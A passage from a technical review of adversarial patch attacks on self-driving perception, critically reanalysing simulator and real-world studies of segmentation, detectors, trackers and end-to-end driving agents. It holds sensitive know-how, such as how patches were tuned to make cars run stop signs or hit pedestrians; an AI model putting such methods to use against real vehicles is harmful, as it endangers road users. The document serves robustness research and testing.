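|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | segmentation | 32.8 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| BiSeNet | segmentation | 25.5 | −5.9 | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | detection | 20.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| RetinaNet | detection | 20.7 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| AdaBins | depth | 14.7 m | +6.5 m | +2.1 m | +6.4 m |
| GLPDepth | depth | 12.8 m | +5.0 m | +4.4 m | +4.7 m |
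| Stereo R-CNN | 3D detection | 51.9 | −8.5 | −8.7 | −10.6 |

The depth networks degrade most relative to their baseline. Z-Mask removes about two thirds of the damage to AdaBins but little of the damage to GLPDepth. LGS hardly helps any of the networks and makes all three object detectors worse.

The results behind these averages varied widely between places. DDRNet lost 12.7 points at one of the double billboards and gained 0.7 at another site. Stereo R-CNN lost 33.2 points at the same double billboard but gained 3.7 elsewhere. With 50 images per set, a change of about one point may be due to chance.

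The near-zero changes in average precision for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet do not show that those detectors are robust. Nesti and colleagues point out that the patch visibly disturbs the detections and that Z-Mask covers the patch fairly accurately, but neither effect changes average precision much. The score covers every class and every labelled object in the scene, and CARLA labels objects in finer detail than a detector can be expected to resolve, so a few errors near the billboard make little difference. They call for a better measure. One option would be to count only missed objects and false boxes near the patch.

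They also tested whether three methods could detect that an image contained a patch. The score is the chance that a method rates a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Faster R-CNN, Z-Mask scored 0.50 at the first billboard and 1.00 at the second. For the patch on the truck, all three methods scored between 0.52 and 0.58 with both two-dimensional detectors. Z-Mask's score therefore depended heavily on where the patch was, and testing it at only one of these sites could have been misleading.

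These tests used patches optimised against the networks but not against the defences. An attacker who knew about Z-Mask could include it in the optimisation, so the benefit in the table is an optimistic estimate. Later work has reused the scenes for other defences. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), for instance, places random objects around one of the double billboards.

### Networks that learned from photographs

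The unpatched scores in the table are low. DDRNet scores 33 on CARLA's images, whereas Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, list a DDRNet score of 78 on the photographs of Cityscapes. They say such gaps arise because CARLA's images look different from the photographs on which the networks were trained, and because CARLA's labels are too fine. Only the first reason is a weakness of the network. The mIoU can also drop because a class with a few pixels in the scene scores zero and counts as much as "road".

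Unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy as much as an adversarial attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested FCOS3D, which locates objects in three dimensions, on the same street photographs with attacks, artificial snow and random noise. Its average precision fell from 29.8 on clean images to 2.6 under the strongest of three pixel attacks, 2.1 with snow and 3.6 with noise.

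Attack gain subtracts the unpatched error rate, which removes the errors that rendering causes by itself but not the interaction between rendering and attack. Rendering can therefore make a patch look more or less dangerous than it would be on the road. For example, a detector might report a sign when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and a patch might lower that confidence by 0.2. If the detector is 0.9 confident in a photograph of the unpatched sign, it still finds the sign when the patch is added. If it is only 0.6 confident in the rendered image, it misses the patched sign, and the patch looks more dangerous than it is. If it is 0.45 confident in the rendered image, it misses the sign with or without the patch, and the patch looks harmless.

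### Retraining the detector on CARLA images

Li and colleagues also tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in CARLA. The public versions, trained on photographs, did poorly there, so the team first trained both further on CARLA images. They then optimised patches and whole-car textures against the retrained detectors, using images taken from 20 metres behind a moving car. For the test, they drove the car through a different CARLA map and evaluated 400 frames.

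In the table, a box is correct for AP if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. The success rate is the share of the original detections that disappeared. DAS and TPA are published methods for optimising textures.

| Pattern on the car | YOLOv5 AP | Success rate | YOLOv3 AP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | – | 99.5 | – |
| Random patch | 24.3 | 75.4% | 45.4 | 66.8% |
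| Optimised patch | 16.5 | 86.5% | 36.0 | 83.3% |
| Random texture | 98.2 | – | 99.3 | – |
| DAS texture | 56.2 | 80.3% | 65.8 | 74.2% |
| TPA texture | 62.5 | 75.1% | 63.9 | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that patches are more effective than textures, which is true of the total damage but not of the damage due to optimisation. YOLOv5 lost 83 points to the optimised patch and 75.5 to a random patch, so optimisation added fewer than eight. With the DAS texture, optimisation caused almost all of the 44-point loss. These detectors are highly sensitive to large rectangles stuck on a car, whatever is printed on them, and the texture results show that they are also sensitive to the pattern itself.

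How much of the drop in AP comes from optimising the patch also depends on the map. On a second map, a random patch lowered YOLOv5's AP from 99.1 to 58.2 and an optimised patch lowered it to 37.2, so optimisation accounted for 21 points of the drop.

The two measures sometimes differ on how severe an attack is. With the DAS texture, YOLOv5 lost 80% of its detections but still had an AP of 56, probably because AP includes low-confidence boxes, while the success rate only counts boxes above some threshold. A driving system normally applies a threshold too, so the success rate is closer to what the rest of the car would receive.

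It is unclear how much of the random patch's effect comes from the retraining. A detector with an AP of 99.8 may have learned the exact look of CARLA's cars from behind, so that anything unfamiliar on the boot could disturb it. The tables include only retrained detectors, so this can't be checked against the originals. The DAS texture lowered AP by 34 points here, but one that Suryanto and colleagues tested in CARLA barely affected YOLOv3. Retraining could explain the difference, but the two teams also used different views and separately optimised textures.

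### One speed-sign detector, trained three ways

A test of speed-limit signs gives a better idea of how much the training images matter. In *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the chip-verification conference DVCon, Nader, Hatab and colleagues connected CARLA, a detector and a separate model of the car's motion through Siemens software that lets them exchange data while running. The framework can make the car follow whatever speed limit the detector reads, but the published scores come from fixed sets of images.

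The team trained the YOLOX-Small detector separately on photographs, on CARLA images and on both. They altered the camera frames directly and left the signs unchanged. They used two attacks, one that takes a single step along the gradient and one that repeats that step. As a defence, they trained a second network to estimate the added noise and subtract it.

The attack needs labels, which don't exist while the simulator is running, so the team treated the detector's output on the clean frame as the correct answer for both the attack and the scores. Recall is the share of those original detections that remain after the attack, and precision is the share of detections on the attacked frame that match an original one. This keeps the detector's ordinary mistakes out of the scores, but it also leaves out any sign the detector missed on the clean frame.

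| Condition | Photographs: precision / recall | CARLA: precision / recall | Both: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.34 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| Single step, defended | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.87 |
| Repeated steps | 0.003 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.41 | 0.01 / 0.23 |
| Repeated steps, defended | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.86 |

Under the single-step attack, the detector trained and tested on photographs kept 19% of its detections, while the one trained and tested on CARLA images kept 86%. A tester using only CARLA would have considered the design fairly robust to this attack. Against repeated steps, the defence restored precision to 0.71 on photographs but only 0.19 in CARLA, where most reported signs were still false.

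The full-size defence increased the processing time per image from 0.04 to 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres during the added time, and open-loop scores don't account for this delay.

### The original network or a retrained one

The tester has to choose between two flawed measurements. Testing the original network on rendered images combines the effect of the rendering with the effect of the attack. Retraining the network on rendered images removes most of the rendering effect, but the test then measures a network that no car uses. This matters because sensitivity varies a lot between networks that do the same job. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found that two small classifiers that researchers had used for years as standard test subjects were significantly easier to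 fool than general-purpose designs.

A smaller adjustment than full retraining is to update only the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. CARLA-GeAR did this for three of its seven networks, using 100 CARLA images without billboards. The learned filters stay the same, so the adapted network is closer to the original than a fully retrained one. This is probably the best compromise when the tester has the weights, though the network cannot learn from it what CARLA's trees or pavements look like.

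Retraining is more informative if the tester keeps both the original and the retrained network and runs each on photographs and on rendered images. Comparing the two networks on photographs with the same alteration pasted in shows the effect of retraining. Comparing the retrained network's losses on photographs and on rendered images shows the effect of the image type. Nader and colleagues report only the photograph-trained detector on photographs and the CARLA-trained detector on CARLA images, so the gap between 19% and 86% could come from the detector, the images or both.

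### Do rankings carry over to real images?

A ranking might still be reliable even if the absolute scores are not. The safest comparisons test one network in matched scenes, such as the same patch on two billboards or in two kinds of weather, because any constant effect of rendering applies to both scenes. These comparisons show which condition is worse in the simulator, and so which one to photograph first.

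Some attacks ranked in the same order across training sets. In the speed-sign test, the repeated-step attack did more damage than the single-step attack with all three sets. This is unsurprising, since the repeated attack is a stronger search of the same kind.

Rankings of networks look much less stable. The 2022 segmentation study tested patches on photographs with the original networks, then trained the networks further on 600 CARLA images and optimised new patches for CARLA. The table combines its results with those of CARLA-GeAR to compare the same two network designs under three set-ups. It gives the mean loss in mIoU points, relative to a random patch in the first two rows and to no patch in the third.

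| Set-up | DDRNet | BiSeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs, original networks | 8 | 18 |
| Patch rendered at three billboards, retrained networks | 7 | 4 |
| Patch rendered in CARLA-GeAR's ten situations | 3 | 6 |

BiSeNet is more sensitive than DDRNet on photographs and in CARLA-GeAR, but DDRNet is the more sensitive one after retraining. This is weak evidence that retraining changes what the tester measures, because the second row comes from three billboards, and BiSeNet lost more than DDRNet at one of them.

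The same study shows that the order of patches by strength can also change between photographs and a simulator. Nesti and colleagues optimised some patches at one fixed position in the image and others over varying sizes and positions. When pasted into photographs, the fixed-position patches were stronger, lowering DDRNet's mIoU to 55, compared with 65 for the others. On CARLA's billboards, the fixed-position patches had almost no effect, while the others still worked. The change of view caused this reversal, not the difference between photographs and rendering. A ranking from patches pasted flat into photographs can therefore be less realistic than one from a simulator.

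How defences rank depends on the attack. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compares several in CARLA and, like CARLA-GeAR, finds LGS weak. Two defences trained to find and cut out patches removed noisy-looking ones perfectly, but missed a mosaic-like pattern that resembled its surroundings. Testing with only noisy patches, whether in a simulator or on a street, would rank these two far too high.

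Fewer studies check rendered results directly against real photographs. The ranking of car textures that Lou and colleagues found in CARLA held only partly on a printed model car. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a design that could add to this evidence. It compares its patches with three earlier methods on photographs, using grey, white and noise patches as controls, and then tests patches in CARLA on trucks, whose flat surfaces suit a rectangular patch. If every method and control goes through both stages, the tester can compare the two rankings directly.

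## When a missed detection makes the car fail

Open-loop scores count errors in separate images, but to stop at a stop sign, a car only has to detect it once, early enough to brake, and then keep it in memory. How many missed frames the car can tolerate depends on its tracker and its braking distance.

In modular driving software, the detector's errors reach the planner, which chooses a path and a speed, only through the tracker.

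### How a tracker handles missed frames

A tracker keeps a list of objects with an estimated position and velocity for each. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design:

1. For each new frame, a Kalman filter predicts where every listed object should be, based on its last position and velocity.
2. The tracker compares these predictions with the detector's new boxes and pairs the ones that overlap most.
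3. It corrects the position and velocity of each paired object using the new box.
4. It adds a new object to the list only after the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms.
5. It deletes an object only after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box. Until then, the planner still receives the predicted position.

If the detector misses a sign with probability $m$ in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all of $R$ given frames is $m^R$. This chance depends heavily on $R$, and driving systems differ widely in the settings that determine $R$. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) takes values for these settings from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and from a research paper on tracking. The table applies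 them to a car at 35 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames per second.

| Setting | $H$ | $R$ | Distance driven in $R$ frames | All $R$ missed, $m$ = 90% | All $R$ missed, $m$ = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 4 m | 59% | 90% |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 5 m | 53% | 89% |
| Research paper | 4 | 40 | 31 m | 1.5% | 45% |

With the research setting, a patch that hides the sign in nine frames out of ten will rarely erase it from the list. With Apollo's setting, the same patch erases the sign in about half of all six-frame windows. A longer approach contains more windows, so erasure becomes more likely. Over 80 frames, or four seconds, the chance of a run of 40 misses, which the research setting requires, is 7% at a miss rate of 90% and 80% at a miss rate of 98%.

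Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate above 98% to erase an object. They calculate this rate as 59 out of 60, assuming 30 frames per second and $R = 60$. It is a rule of thumb for a tracker that is slow to drop lost objects, not a general threshold. Even at that rate, the detector would miss the object in every frame of a given 60-frame run only 36% of the time. With the settings of Apollo or Autoware, a much weaker patch would be enough.

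### Braking distance

A car that drives at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 mph, which is 15.6 m/s, and a firm deceleration of 6 m/s², this is about 20 metres. A sign that enters the tracker's list after that point comes too late. At 25 mph the distance is only 10 metres, so the detector has longer to find the sign and sees it at a larger size.

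For the car to run the stop sign at 35 mph, the sign has to be missing from the tracker's list 20 metres before the stop line. If the tracker has already listed the sign and $R$ is 40, the misses have to begin 31 metres earlier, 51 metres before the line. Many detectors can't find even a clean sign from that far away. With those detectors, the tracker hasn't listed the sign yet, so the patch only has to keep it off the list. The rule about $H$ then helps the attacker, because at a miss rate of 90%, the chance that four given frames all contain a detection is 0.01%.

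All these figures assume independent frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 90%, but a miss follows a miss 98% of the time. The chance of 40 misses in a row then rises from 1.5% to 41%. Detections also cluster, so the chance of four in a row rises from 0.01% to 5.5%. Clustering makes the car more likely both to lose a sign and to register one, and the average miss rate alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

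### Published stop-sign patches in a closed loop

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign patches make a car run the sign. They chose the strongest published attack for each of four detectors and added a second one for YOLOv3. They couldn't get the original code, so they rebuilt two of the three attack methods and used sign images from the developers of the third.

Wang and colleagues printed the signs at full size and set them up beside a real road on sunny days. They filmed with an iPhone along a car's direction of travel, whereas earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign. Filming ran from 45 metres down to 4 metres, where the stop line leaves the camera's view. They divided this approach into eight five-metre stretches and a final one-metre stretch, and computed each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

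The car drove in SVL, a simulator for complete driving systems. The simulator supplied the true position of the stop sign in every frame, and the program randomly dropped that detection at the miss rate measured for that distance. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of the frames in one stretch, the program dropped 60% of the detections there. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, then to Apollo's lane-following planner, and finally to standard controllers for speed and steering. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting from varying starting positions.

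Averaged over the nine stretches, YOLOv2 missed the patched signs in 71.2% of cases, YOLOv3 in 53% under each of two attacks, YOLOv5 in 41.0% and Faster R-CNN in 5.2%. The car did not cross the stop line in any run. Most misses happened far from the sign, where they did no harm. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 still found one of the patched signs in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres. The tracker had therefore always listed the sign in time.

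The 71.2% miss rate is also a poor measure of the patch's effect. YOLOv2 missed every clean sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate without a patch was already 66%, so the patch raised it by about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The zero violation rates also need qualifying. With ten runs per setting, a true rate of up to about a quarter could produce no violations. Wang and colleagues' later comparison leaves out the speeds at which the car ran a clean sign (30 and 35 mph for YOLOv2, 35 mph for YOLOv3). The results depend on how hard the car brakes, too. At 35 mph with YOLOv5 and the original patch, the car never ran the sign when it braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², which takes 36 metres to stop the car, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.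 Some of these may be ordinary failures, since there is no figure for a clean sign with gentle braking. So the claim that existing patches have no effect on the driving holds for a car that brakes late and hard.

### Optimising for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues attributed the weak results to how earlier attacks sampled the sign's size. In expectation over transformation, the attacks they examined drew the sign's size in the image evenly from some range, but the sizes recorded by a camera on a moving car aren't evenly distributed.

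In a pinhole camera with focal length $\lambda$ in pixels, a sign of width $W$ at distance $D$ appears $s = \lambda W / D$ pixels wide. A car that starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at constant speed $v$, with a camera taking $\eta$ frames per second, is at $D = D_0 - vn/\eta$ after $n$ frames. Substituting $D = \lambda W/s$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{\lambda W}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dn}{ds} = \frac{\eta \lambda W}{v\,s^2}.$$

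The derivative is the number of frames per pixel of size, so a size of 30 pixels is four times as common as one of 60. The first correction therefore draws each size $s_i$ with probability

$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}.$$

This amounts to sampling distances evenly instead of sizes. For signs between 30 and 100 pixels wide, 71% of the frames show a sign smaller than 60 pixels, compared with only 43% if sizes are sampled evenly. The formula assumes a constant speed, but a car that is already braking spends more frames close to the sign.

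The second correction limits the search to a useful range of distances. It excludes views inside the braking distance, where the car can no longer stop in time, and views so far away that the detector rarely finds even a clean sign. A narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a test with rendered images, a pattern optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 70.5% of cases on average, compared with 51.9% for one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The pattern optimised for the wider range worked 98.6% of the time at 4 to 5 metres, which is too close for the car to stop, but at most 6.1% of the time between 5 and 20 metres.

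Wang and colleagues call the combination SysAdv. They optimised new patches with it, printed and filmed them, and repeated the simulated drives. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Detector and speed | Original patch | Sizes by $1/s^2$ only | Limited range only | Both (SysAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
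| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. Each correction alone added 20 to 30 points, so most of the increase required both. In the same comparisons, the detectors' average miss rate rose only from 55% to 74%, so a tester who relied on the miss rate would have underestimated the change in driving.

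YOLOv5 at 25 mph is the main exception. The first SysAdv patch caused no violations there, because it hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. The 10% in the table, a single run out of ten, comes from a further version smoothed with a total variation term. The miss rates by distance show what the smoothing did:

| Distance | Original patch | SysAdv | SysAdv with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
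| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 51.7% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% | 23.8% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% | 66.1% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% | 97.7% |

The smoothed patch works better than the other patch close up but much worse at 20 to 25 metres. It would probably fail at 35 mph, where the other patch succeeded in every run, because the car must start braking at about 20 metres. The most damaging pattern therefore depends on the speed, so a tester who wants the worst case has to search separately for each speed.

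The results were different for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues took a published shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, placed it digitally in real videos, and measured miss rates as before. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the SysAdv version in 82%, so existing attacks are not always harmless. But the comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so we can't tell how many collisions the detector would have caused without either pattern. With YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, the car hit the pedestrian in every run with either pattern.

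### Measured miss rates in place of rendered images

In this hybrid design, the detector processes only real footage, with real ink, light and lens. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the simulator's images look like photographs, as it does in every test on rendered images. The simulator supplies the tracking, braking and steering, which are easier to model than the look of a printed pattern.

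In return, the design discards most of the detail in the detector's input and output. The program draws each miss independently, so it loses the clusters of misses in the film. Replaying stretches of the filmed sequence of hits and misses, or fitting a model in which each frame depends on the last, would keep them. The miss rate also depends only on distance, so the program applies the rate from the straight approach even when the sign looks different because the car drifts sideways or the road curves. Finally, the program treats each detection as either perfect or absent, whereas a real detector may also misplace the box or mislabel the sign.

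Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, also inject errors instead of rendering a patch. They used the MetaDrive simulator to test OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. A patch on the car ahead causes the network to estimate the distance wrongly, so their program changes that estimate whenever the gap falls below 80 metres. They took the sizes of the errors from earlier attack studies. Since the error occurs every time, the experiment measures what happens once a patch has worked, but not how often a patch would work.

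Chen and colleagues added two safeguards that attack studies usually omit: a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and automatic emergency braking. In their model, the first stage of braking begins when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8. A car doing 50 mph behind one doing 30 mph starts to brake at a gap of about 53 metres. If the emergency brake uses the same network and that network places the car ahead 15 metres too far away, braking starts at about 38 metres instead. They found that an independent sensor for the emergency brake was critical. Attacks on the steering remained hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more accidents.

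The result also depends on how much of a real car's software the test includes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, that a detector, a tracker and a predictor that researchers have joined may behave differently from a full driving system. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may skip the prediction if the object moves too slowly. The Irvine study also combined parts of different systems, and its software had only a camera to find the sign. A car with a map that marks stop signs would have the sign's location even if the detector never found it. LiDAR could detect vehicles and pedestrians that the camera misses, but researchers had tested only four of the review's 59 attacks on detection or localisation against software that combines sensors.

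*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) connects the complete Autoware driving system to AWSIM, a simulator from the same project, and delays the LiDAR data until the car fails to detect an obstacle. The attack changes the timing of the sensor data but not its content, so the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to adversarial examples. The same set-up could test a patch against a complete tracker, planner and controller, but the test would again rely on rendered images.

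### Moving or relabelling an object

Trackers protect well against missing boxes but less well against misplaced ones. Jia and colleagues optimised a patch on the back of a car so that the detector replaces the true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the correct box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. If so, the tracker keeps the phantom car for up to $R$ frames and doesn't list the real one for $H$ frames. At 30 frames per second, with $R = 60$ and $H = 6$, the phantom lasts up to two seconds and the real car is missing for a fifth of a second.

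The tests used 20 video clips with digitally altered frames. When the attack fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, it misled the tracker in nearly every case, while simply erasing the box for three frames worked in at most 25% of cases. Three fooled frames out of a hundred would barely change an attack success rate measured per frame. No car drove in these tests, so it is unknown how often the error would have led to braking or a crash.

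A wrong label can have a similar effect, because Apollo and Autoware are less likely to match a box to a tracked object of another type. Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle" in recorded data. After half a second, their tracker had dropped the car and started a new track for the motorcycle. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle would go. They changed the labels directly, without a patch, so the result doesn't show whether a printed pattern could cause this failure.

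*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern painted on a car that shifts the car's detected three-dimensional box as the view changes. The car then seems to cut in, and the car behind it brakes. The attacker needs access to the perception network or a similar one, but doesn't need to know how the tracker or planner works. To catch such failures, a tester has to record each box's position and label and the tracker's output, as well as whether the detector found the object.

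### Patterned shirts in CARLA

A false detection also has to last long enough to change how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They disguised a pattern as a red camellia, chosen because it resembles a stop sign, and put it on pedestrians' shirts in CARLA. They optimised the pattern on YOLOv5, which reported a stop sign in 33% of test images with the pattern and 0.7% of those with the plain flower.

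For the driving tests they needed an agent that obeys stop signs, because one that ignores real signs would have appeared immune to false ones. Of the 27 agents they tried, only SimLingo reliably came to a full stop at stop signs and otherwise kept driving. They suspect that the others learned to ignore stop signs because the CARLA Leaderboard only mildly penalises running them.

The pedestrians stood or walked on the pavement near a junction from which the team had removed the stop sign. In some runs one pedestrian wore the whole pattern, and in others two each wore half, placed so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. SimLingo produces a text description of the scene before it acts, so the team could count how often the description mentioned a stop sign and compare this with the driving. They made ten runs per condition and counted a run as a success only if the car came to a full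 stop while the description mentioned a stop sign.

| Pedestrians | Shirts | Stop-sign reports per run | Runs with a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standing | pattern | 18.2 | 0 |
| One, walking | pattern | 11.4 | 0 |
| Two, standing | ordinary | 21.8 | 0 |
| Two, standing | pattern | 25.8 | 0 |
| Two, walking | ordinary | 13.0 | 1 |
| Two, walking | plain flower | 23.0 | 3 |
| Two, walking | pattern | 22.3 | 5 |

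The number of reports doesn't predict whether the car stops. The standing pair with the pattern produced more reports than the walking pair but never stopped the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair, which moved at about the car's speed, stayed in view longer and slowed the car well before the junction, so that further reports could stop it. SimLingo also reported a stop sign six times per run with no pedestrians present, probably because it associates junctions with stop signs.

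The five stops for the walking pair and none for the standing pair are fairly good evidence that movement matters. If it made no difference, all five stops would fall in the walking group only 1.6% of the time. The evidence that the optimised pattern matters is much weaker. A lead of at least five stops to three over the plain flower would arise by chance about 32% of the time, and a lead of five to one over ordinary shirts about 7% of the time. The team tested the significance of the report counts but not of the stops. In this experiment, two people in red-flowered shirts may have been almost as effective as two wearing an adversarial example.

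The walking condition is also hard to reproduce on a street. The program read the car's exact speed from the simulator and moved the pedestrians to match. Real pedestrians could keep up only with a car moving at walking pace. A single pedestrian did stop the car when the team enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign, so the attack depends on the pattern's size as well as how long it is in view.

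## Testing complete driving agents

With an end-to-end network, the tester looks for errors in the predicted path instead of counting missed signs. The tester still has to let the agent drive in the simulator, because other parts of its program may change or discard the path before it affects the steering.

Wong and colleagues examined the nine open-source agents that teams had submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard by 2023. Early agents often turn images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, like the networks in the painted-line experiments. Most later ones predict waypoints, which are points along the path the car should follow over the next few moments. Two other parts of the agent then determine the steering.

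The first is a PID controller, a standard formula from control engineering. If $e_t$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoints, the steering command is

$$u_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I \sum_{k \le t} e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

where the three constants weight the current error, the accumulated past errors and the latest change. Because of the sum, the command depends partly on earlier frames, so a brief error in the waypoints has less effect than a lasting one.

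Some agents also have rules based on GPS. The Leaderboard describes each route as a series of GPS target points. If the waypoints point too far away from the next target, the agents TCP and NEAT ignore them and steer towards the target.

### Patches for three unmodified agents

Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and an older agent called Rails, which outputs commands directly and uses no GPS targets. All three see the road through cameras alone. The team left their code, weights and settings unchanged and proceeded in four steps:

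1. They chose a straight road and a right turn in CARLA's Town 2. Without patches, all three agents drove through both places without an infraction.
2. They drove each agent along the straight road five times and through the turn eight times, because the drives varied more there, and saved the camera images.
3. A program projected a candidate patch into these images and improved it with gradients from the agent's network. The search was white-box for the network, but it had no information about the controller or the GPS rules.
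4. They loaded the finished patch into CARLA as a texture and let the agent drive the Leaderboard scenario.

The search minimised a different loss for each goal. To stop an agent that outputs a brake value $b_t$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $1 - b_t$. For an agent that predicts waypoints $(x_i, y_i)$ relative to the car, it is

$$A = \sum_i \|(x_i, y_i)\|^2,$$

which is small when all the waypoints lie close to the car and so leave it nowhere to go. For steering, the loss penalises the distance from a chosen speed $v^*$ and steering value $s^*$:

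$$A = 0.1\,(v - v^*)^2 + 50\,(s - s^*)^2.$$

The patches were large and coarse. The study lists sizes of 12 to 18 pixels and 4 to 6 metres, which appear to be the side lengths of squares. If so, each pixel of the pattern was 25 to 50 centimetres wide, at least ten times as wide as the pixels on CARLA-GeAR's billboards. The stopping attacks used one patch of the smaller size, and the steering attacks used two of the larger.

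### Colour correction and switched-off lighting

CARLA's daylight bleaches a texture's colours, so a patch looks different in the simulator from its source image. Wong and colleagues tried to model this effect but eventually removed it by setting the patch's material to "unlit" and making it emit its own colours. To account for the remaining differences, they randomly scaled the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10% during the search and blurred it to imitate the camera's limited resolution.

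An unlit patch, which the simulator draws without lighting effects, looks the same in sunshine, in shadow and at night. Paint on a road gets darker under clouds and can reflect the sun. Yang and colleagues' painted rectangles, which were calibrated for clear noon, caused about a third less damage at sunset. Wong and colleagues' results therefore show that a pattern with stable colours can mislead these agents, but a printed copy might not.

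### Stopping works on all three agents

On the straight road, the team tested TCP with no patch, with random noise, with an optimised patch without the colour and blur correction, and with a corrected one. The car stopped only for the corrected patch, so the agent does not stop for just any unfamiliar object on the road. The failure of the uncorrected patch also shows how easily colour errors can break the attack, which makes the missing lighting more important.

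The team ran the test three times and succeeded each time, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at the one-sided 95% level. Corrected patches also stopped NEAT and Rails.

The GPS rules don't protect against this attack because they replace only the direction of the path. When the waypoints are bunched up in front of the car, they can point in the right direction but form a path too short to drive. The Leaderboard records this as a failure to complete the route. Without other infractions, the same patch would give a driving score of 10 near the start of a route and 90 near the end, so the score is a poor measure of the agent's sensitivity.

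### Steering attacks and the agent's safeguards

The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the oncoming lane on the straight road, and to make it drive straight on at the right turn. None of them worked at first. The patches changed the direction that TCP's and NEAT's networks predicted, but the steering commands stayed close to those of a normal drive.

To find out why, the team replaced the network's direction with a constant left turn, which is a stronger error than most patches could cause. They also repeated tests with the GPS rules switched off.

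| Condition | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, agent unchanged | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Constant wrong direction, agent unchanged | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Patch, GPS rules off | leaves lane | still takes the turn |
| Constant wrong direction, GPS rules off | leaves lane | leaves lane |

TCP's rules prevent the infraction, because the same patch fails with the rules on and succeeds with them off. NEAT resists the patch even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its PID controller. But the controller passed on the constant wrong direction, so it does not block wrong directions in general. The patch only weakened the predicted right turn for part of the approach. That error was probably too small or too brief to change the car's course, so a stronger patch might succeed.

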